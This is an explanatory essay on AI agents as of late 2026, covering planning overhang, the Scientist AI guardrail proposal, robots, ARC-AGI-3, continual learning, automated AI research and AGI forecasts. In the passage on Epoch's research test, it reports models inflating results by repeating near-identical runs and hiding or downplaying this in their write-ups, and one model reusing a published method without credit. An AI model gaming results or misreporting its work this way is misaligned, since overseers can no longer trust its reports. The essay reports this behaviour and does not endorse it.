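For a few years, the most capable AI systems mostly answered questions, which gave people time to get used to them before they could act. Agents built on language models also reason in words, which people can read, whereas AlphaZero's network produced only numbers. And generative models can help supervise agents. For example, the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly to help analyse some 1,300 extremely long transcripts.

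That example also shows that the benefit is limited, because the investigators said their AI helpers were often unreliable. More importantly, extra time helps only if people spend it on the right problem. Lawmakers spent much of it writing rules about generated content, and OpenAI still missed signs of trouble among its own agents for weeks.

The "planning overhang" argument, that language models give later agents ready-made planning skills, supports the opposite conclusion. If agents had come first, the early ones would have planned poorly, and people could have learned from their failures while the stakes were low.

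Better planning tools can also help agents more than they help people. Suppose people plan at a level of 100, and an agent without a language model plans at 40. If a language model used for planning improves from 90 to 100, people gain nothing because they already plan that well, but an agent that relies on the model gains 10 points. Both benefit only when the model improves beyond 100. On this view, even research that makes language models more dependable could make later agents more dangerous, unless it also helps people control agents.

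The record since 2022 counts against the most worrying version of this argument, in which capable agents appear suddenly. Auto-GPT was unreliable even with GPT-4, and the length of tasks that agents could finish took about four years to grow from seconds to hours, so people had a period of weak agents to learn from. But that period was short, and pre-training probably supplied much of the knowledge of software that the July agents used.

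Agents trained only on rewards would not obviously have been safer than today's agents. They would have fitted Cohen's assumptions better, and they would have lacked both a foundation of human behaviour and reasoning that people could read.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building highly capable AI systems that never become agents. Their design, Scientist AI, would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities.

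An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would write. People deceive one another and try to preserve themselves, so Bengio and colleagues don't consider imitation safe either. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain what people write. Asked whether an airline owes a traveller a refund, it would weigh possible reasons for what the airline's staff had written, including that they were mistaken, and estimate the probability that the refund was due, rather than continue the conversation as a member of staff might.

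Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to stop goals from developing. The training objective would not depend on the system's effects on the world. The system could also make predictions about an imaginary world in which it did not exist, so that it could not make a forecast come true by publishing it. They argue that more computing power would make such a system safer by bringing it closer to the solution of its training objective, which has a single best solution.

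Researchers could use the Scientist AI to speed up their work, including research on how to build superintelligent AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* doubted that the proposed system would stay free of goals. The commenter argued that a powerful generator of hypotheses would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals. The proposal is a research plan, so there was no working system to test these claims on.

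Scientist AI faces a more immediate commercial difficulty, because it resembles Karnofsky's tool AI and Gwern's economic objection applies to it too. The guardrail is the best answer, since it lets companies have agents while making those agents safer. But it would have to recognise harm spread over a long series of actions, each of which might look harmless.

### Can anyone choose the order?

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that people may be able to influence which big changes from AI come first. It describes three possible paths:

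| Path | What happens first |
|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced agents |
| Turbocharged economy | Increasingly capable agents spread through business, and society learns to handle them by trial and error |
| Epistemics first | AI improves how people find information, make decisions and cooperate, and capable agents follow |

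Forethought considers the first path unusually dangerous, because people would face superintelligent agents with today's institutions. It suggests investing in other uses of AI so that they arrive earlier, particularly tools that help people judge evidence and coordinate. On the third path, the danger is that AI people rely on for information could mislead them on a large scale.

Forethought defends work on earlier changes against the possible objection that it is a distraction because only the most advanced AI matters. It argues that technology rarely advances in one large jump, and that people working today are better placed to influence the changes that come soonest. It is more confident that the order matters than it is about which order to expect.

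DeepMind and OpenAI worked hard on agents in the 2010s, but generative models still gained broad abilities first because text was abundant. Money and effort could not easily have reversed that order. Forethought's proposal is more realistic for applications that today's models can nearly support, where a lack of investment may be the main obstacle. Even there, people have to agree on which capabilities should come first. Supporters of Scientist AI want to hold agents back, while the planning overhang argument implies that researchers should have built them sooner.

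Companies have some control over timing. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of its model development and delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. A single company can't slow the whole field this way if its competitors continue, but it can decide when its own agents may spend money or access the internet without approval, whichever technology matured first.

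## What has not arrived by December 2026, and the forecasts for it

Agents that can break into a hardened network still fall short at a lot of ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work in November. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

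Four decision-making abilities have lagged for years: handling physical objects, playing unfamiliar games, learning on the job, and doing research that has no clear measure of success. During 2026, models largely caught up on unfamiliar games.

### Robots

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is good evidence that a robot can do a narrow job in a real workplace.

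Sorting suits a robot because a mistake with one part doesn't affect the next, so one mistake in 25 is only a nuisance. Household chores often involve many connected steps. If clearing a table took 20 steps and each had a 96% chance of success, the robot would complete all of them without a mistake only 44% of the time. It could try again after dropping a spoon, but not after dropping a glass. Homes also vary more than factories, where engineers can control the lighting, the position of the bins and the kinds of part that arrive.

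Robots also practice slowly. A robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt can make 720 attempts a day, so it would need about 20 years to match the 5.3 million attempts DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. A thousand robots could do it in about a week, but someone would have to crumple the shirts again and judge the results. The factory result is therefore weak evidence about when robots will do the laundry. In 2016, researchers gave that an even chance of being feasible within six years.

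### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Much of the problem was the scaffold, the software around the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of dropping it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had passed the first level with the official scaffold, Sol completed all six levels with the new settings, according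 to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which lets a model keep notes of its choice, and 99.9% with one that preserves its earlier reasoning. With the second scaffold, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote out the rules of each game as logical statements and used a shorthand of its own to track the situation and plan moves. With the standard scaffold, the test cost about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort but $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model then finished the games in fewer actions.

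Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that rival developers can't use the scaffold behind the 99.9% score, so the lower score is better for comparing models. The 99.9% score is a fairer measure of what the agent can do, since human players also remember their earlier moves and the reasons for them. The ability isn't confined to one company. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

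These games are closed and predictable, and the organisers say solving them doesn't prove general intelligence. Even so, the result comes close to what OpenAI wanted from Universe in 2016, an agent that quickly learns games it has never seen.

### Learning on the job

Astra worked out each game while playing it, but playing did not change its parameters. The agents people use still lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release.

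In Patel's interview, Karpathy compared a model's parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel quantified the difference using the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its parameters hold about 0.07 bits per training token, while its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads during use, roughly 35 million times as much.

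Developers have two partial remedies. An agent can save notes and read them before its next job, but it has to choose what to write down, and the notes take up room in its context. Developers can also retrain the model on records of the agent's work, but they need a way to tell which actions were good, and the new training can weaken old skills.

In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a direct test of whether models get better at a complex board game through repeated attempts. The models struggled to improve. The test came out before GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

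Continual learning also affects how to interpret METR's time horizons, because METR times people who are new to each task. An agent that retains nothing from earlier tasks could match a new contractor on every task and still be less useful than an experienced employee.

### Research without a score

Agents already do very well on research problems with a measurable result. Anthropic had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. In mathematics, where a proof can be checked, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem.

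Sol did much worse when Epoch AI asked it to invent a new way of training language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which also included Claude Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model trains itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

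On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and it relied partly on gains that Epoch considered out of scope. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, which can produce an apparent gain by chance alone. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above that method's average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. A researcher would have to check all such work closely, which would use up much of the time the models save.

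Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the difficulty is in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors reviewed its work as they would a conference submission and gave it 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other, both clear rejections.

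The agents did all the engineering without help. Their early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

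Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Epoch's test measured performance rather than reviewers' opinions, and it also found that agents did poorly when they had to decide for themselves what was worth pursuing. The contrast with Anthropic's experiment fits the way developers train agents. They can reward a model for improving a score, but they have no comparable signal for recognising that a research question is unproductive.

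Researchers at OpenAI report a similar division of labour, although it's shifting. Those in pre-training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said an idea started to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack "research taste", but one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

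### Four views of what comes next

David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents would come to learn mainly from their own experience. They argued that a system that imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know. Future agents would learn over months or years instead of in short conversations. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's sleep or exam marks, rather than someone's opinion of an answer.

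Part of this has happened. Developers now rely heavily on rewards that depend on results, but learning over months has not arrived, and today's general agents still begin as language models.

Sutton goes further and, by Patel's account, thinks an AI should work everything out from raw experience, as an animal does. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing, since a zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built in the ability. He called pre-training a "crappy evolution" that gives a model a similar head start. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way to learn, while pre-training passes on knowledge. The evidence so far supports Karpathy, since agents trained from scratch have excelled mainly in games and simulators, but it doesn't show that imitation will always be necessary.

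LeCun expects progress to require systems built around a learned world model, and doubts that language models can plan well without one. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports him. It planned well because it first built a model of each game, but that model was in words and symbols, without the separate design that LeCun thinks necessary. His argument is much stronger for robots, because the way a wet shirt hangs from a gripper can't be written down in a few lines like the rules of a puzzle.

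Karpathy's "decade of agents" forecast was about agents that could work something like an employee. In October 2025 he said agents still needed more intelligence, better handling of images and sound, the ability to use a computer, and continual learning. He based the ten-year figure on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed or fail. He also thought agents did badly in situations unlike anything on the internet, perhaps because they relied too much on memorised knowledge.

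Fourteen months later, agents use computers well enough for Meta and OpenAI to sell them to the public, and Astra has mastered games it had never seen. Continual learning remains unsolved. In 2026 Karpathy released Autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and tests each change. His forecast runs until about 2035, so it is too early to call it wrong, but two of the gaps he named have narrowed much faster than a ten-year schedule would suggest.

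Others expect present methods to be enough. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people may look back on Astra as the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was created. The company says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)). The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, because changing only two settings nearly tripled an existing model's score. Some abilities that seem missing may already be present but blocked by the software around the model.

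Ajeya Cotra gave a more detailed argument on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. People can usually split a project that takes months into parts, but they can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, some could manage while others carried out the parts, and together they might handle a project of any length without any single agent needing to learn for months.

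Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The failures Kirgis and colleagues found are another reason for doubt, since a manager that abandons the best ideas on the first day will assign the wrong work.

### Dates and definitions

Forecasts for these abilities differ by decades, partly because forecasters define success differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and the public. The table compares the results with AI Digest's survey from around the start of 2025, Cotra's forecast from early 2026, and a November 2026 estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

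| Who | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert 8 hours | Even chance by 2030 |
| Superforecasters | The same | Even chance by 2028 |
| Public | The same | Even chance by 2037 |
| Experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
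| AI Digest's forecasters | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Cotra | AI does all AI research, with no people needed | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

Under the institute's strict definition of AGI, a system on sale must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Legg's standard is closer to an ordinary person's abilities, so an early date for Minimal AGI is compatible with a later one for the institute's AGI. Both definitions leave out physical work, so neither date is a forecast about household robots. The institute covered robotics in a separate survey.

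Definitions can't explain every difference between the forecasts. AI Digest's forecasters set a standard at least as high as the institute's, yet expected it to be met 20 years sooner. They were mostly people who follow AI closely and chose to take part.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% some years later.

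The forecasts for eight-hour tasks already look slow. In the same survey, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen in early 2027 at METR's older, slower rate of one doubling every 196 days. Forecasts that give an even chance by 2028 or 2030 therefore allow for a considerable slowdown, or for trouble measuring such long tasks. The later dates may prove more accurate for real work, because the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data hardly grew between March and October.

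Cotra corrected a similar underestimate early. In January 2026 she forecast that the best agents would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. About a month later METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's original tasks are too short to test that forecast directly. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR published in November, 12 hours in February would grow to about 80 by December, which is far above her first forecast and slightly below her second.

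She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2026. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were still mostly assisting people that autumn. This doesn't count against her, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

Accuracy on near-term forecasts is a poor guide to who is right about AGI. The AI Futures Project found that forecasters in AI Digest's survey predicted 2025 benchmark scores about right. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. The project's own staff did well, with Jonas Vollmer ranking 10th out of 413 and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, but Kokotajlo and a colleague overestimated progress on a test of research engineering.

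### How AI research could shorten the wait

Most of these dates depend on how fast research goes, and AI now does part of that research. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on tasks with a clearly specified goal about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

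The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. For Anthropic's models, including several unreleased ones, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index covers work that is easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the index might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

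Employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Employees answered quickly, and finishing one's own tasks sooner doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

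In a small experiment, two METR researchers randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of work to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up (METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026)). The experiment compared two AI models on a single task with a clear score, so it doesn't show how much faster research is with either model than without AI.

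Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions about Anthropic, so they have to rely on METR's judgement for the central claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a road map" to go faster (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it could disclose that redactions had occurred and how much they mattered.

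The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapidly automated research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

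How much of the acceleration comes from AI is in dispute. METR's rough guess is 80%, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that the computing used for experiments matters too. A company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more of it, so that they can test more ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt:

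pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI doubled a company's research labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. If computing doubled too, progress would be twice as fast. After correcting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Limits on research computing would then slow progress even if the agents kept improving.

Princeton's Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study of open-ended research, expect the parts of research that AI can't do to limit the gains. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is

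1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI makes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |

The law makes research judgement the most important of the missing abilities. While people still have to choose the questions and check the results, even much faster programming brings only a modest overall gain. If agents could do those parts too, the limit would rise steeply. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led under supervision has already risen, from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident about this.

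At twice the old pace, an ability that was four years away would arrive in two. If the pace doubled again after the first year, it would arrive in a year and a half. Continual learning could speed up this much, because researchers can test new methods entirely in software. Robots would probably benefit less. AI can design a better gripper or training method in an afternoon, but people still have to build the robots, which then have to train on real shirts.
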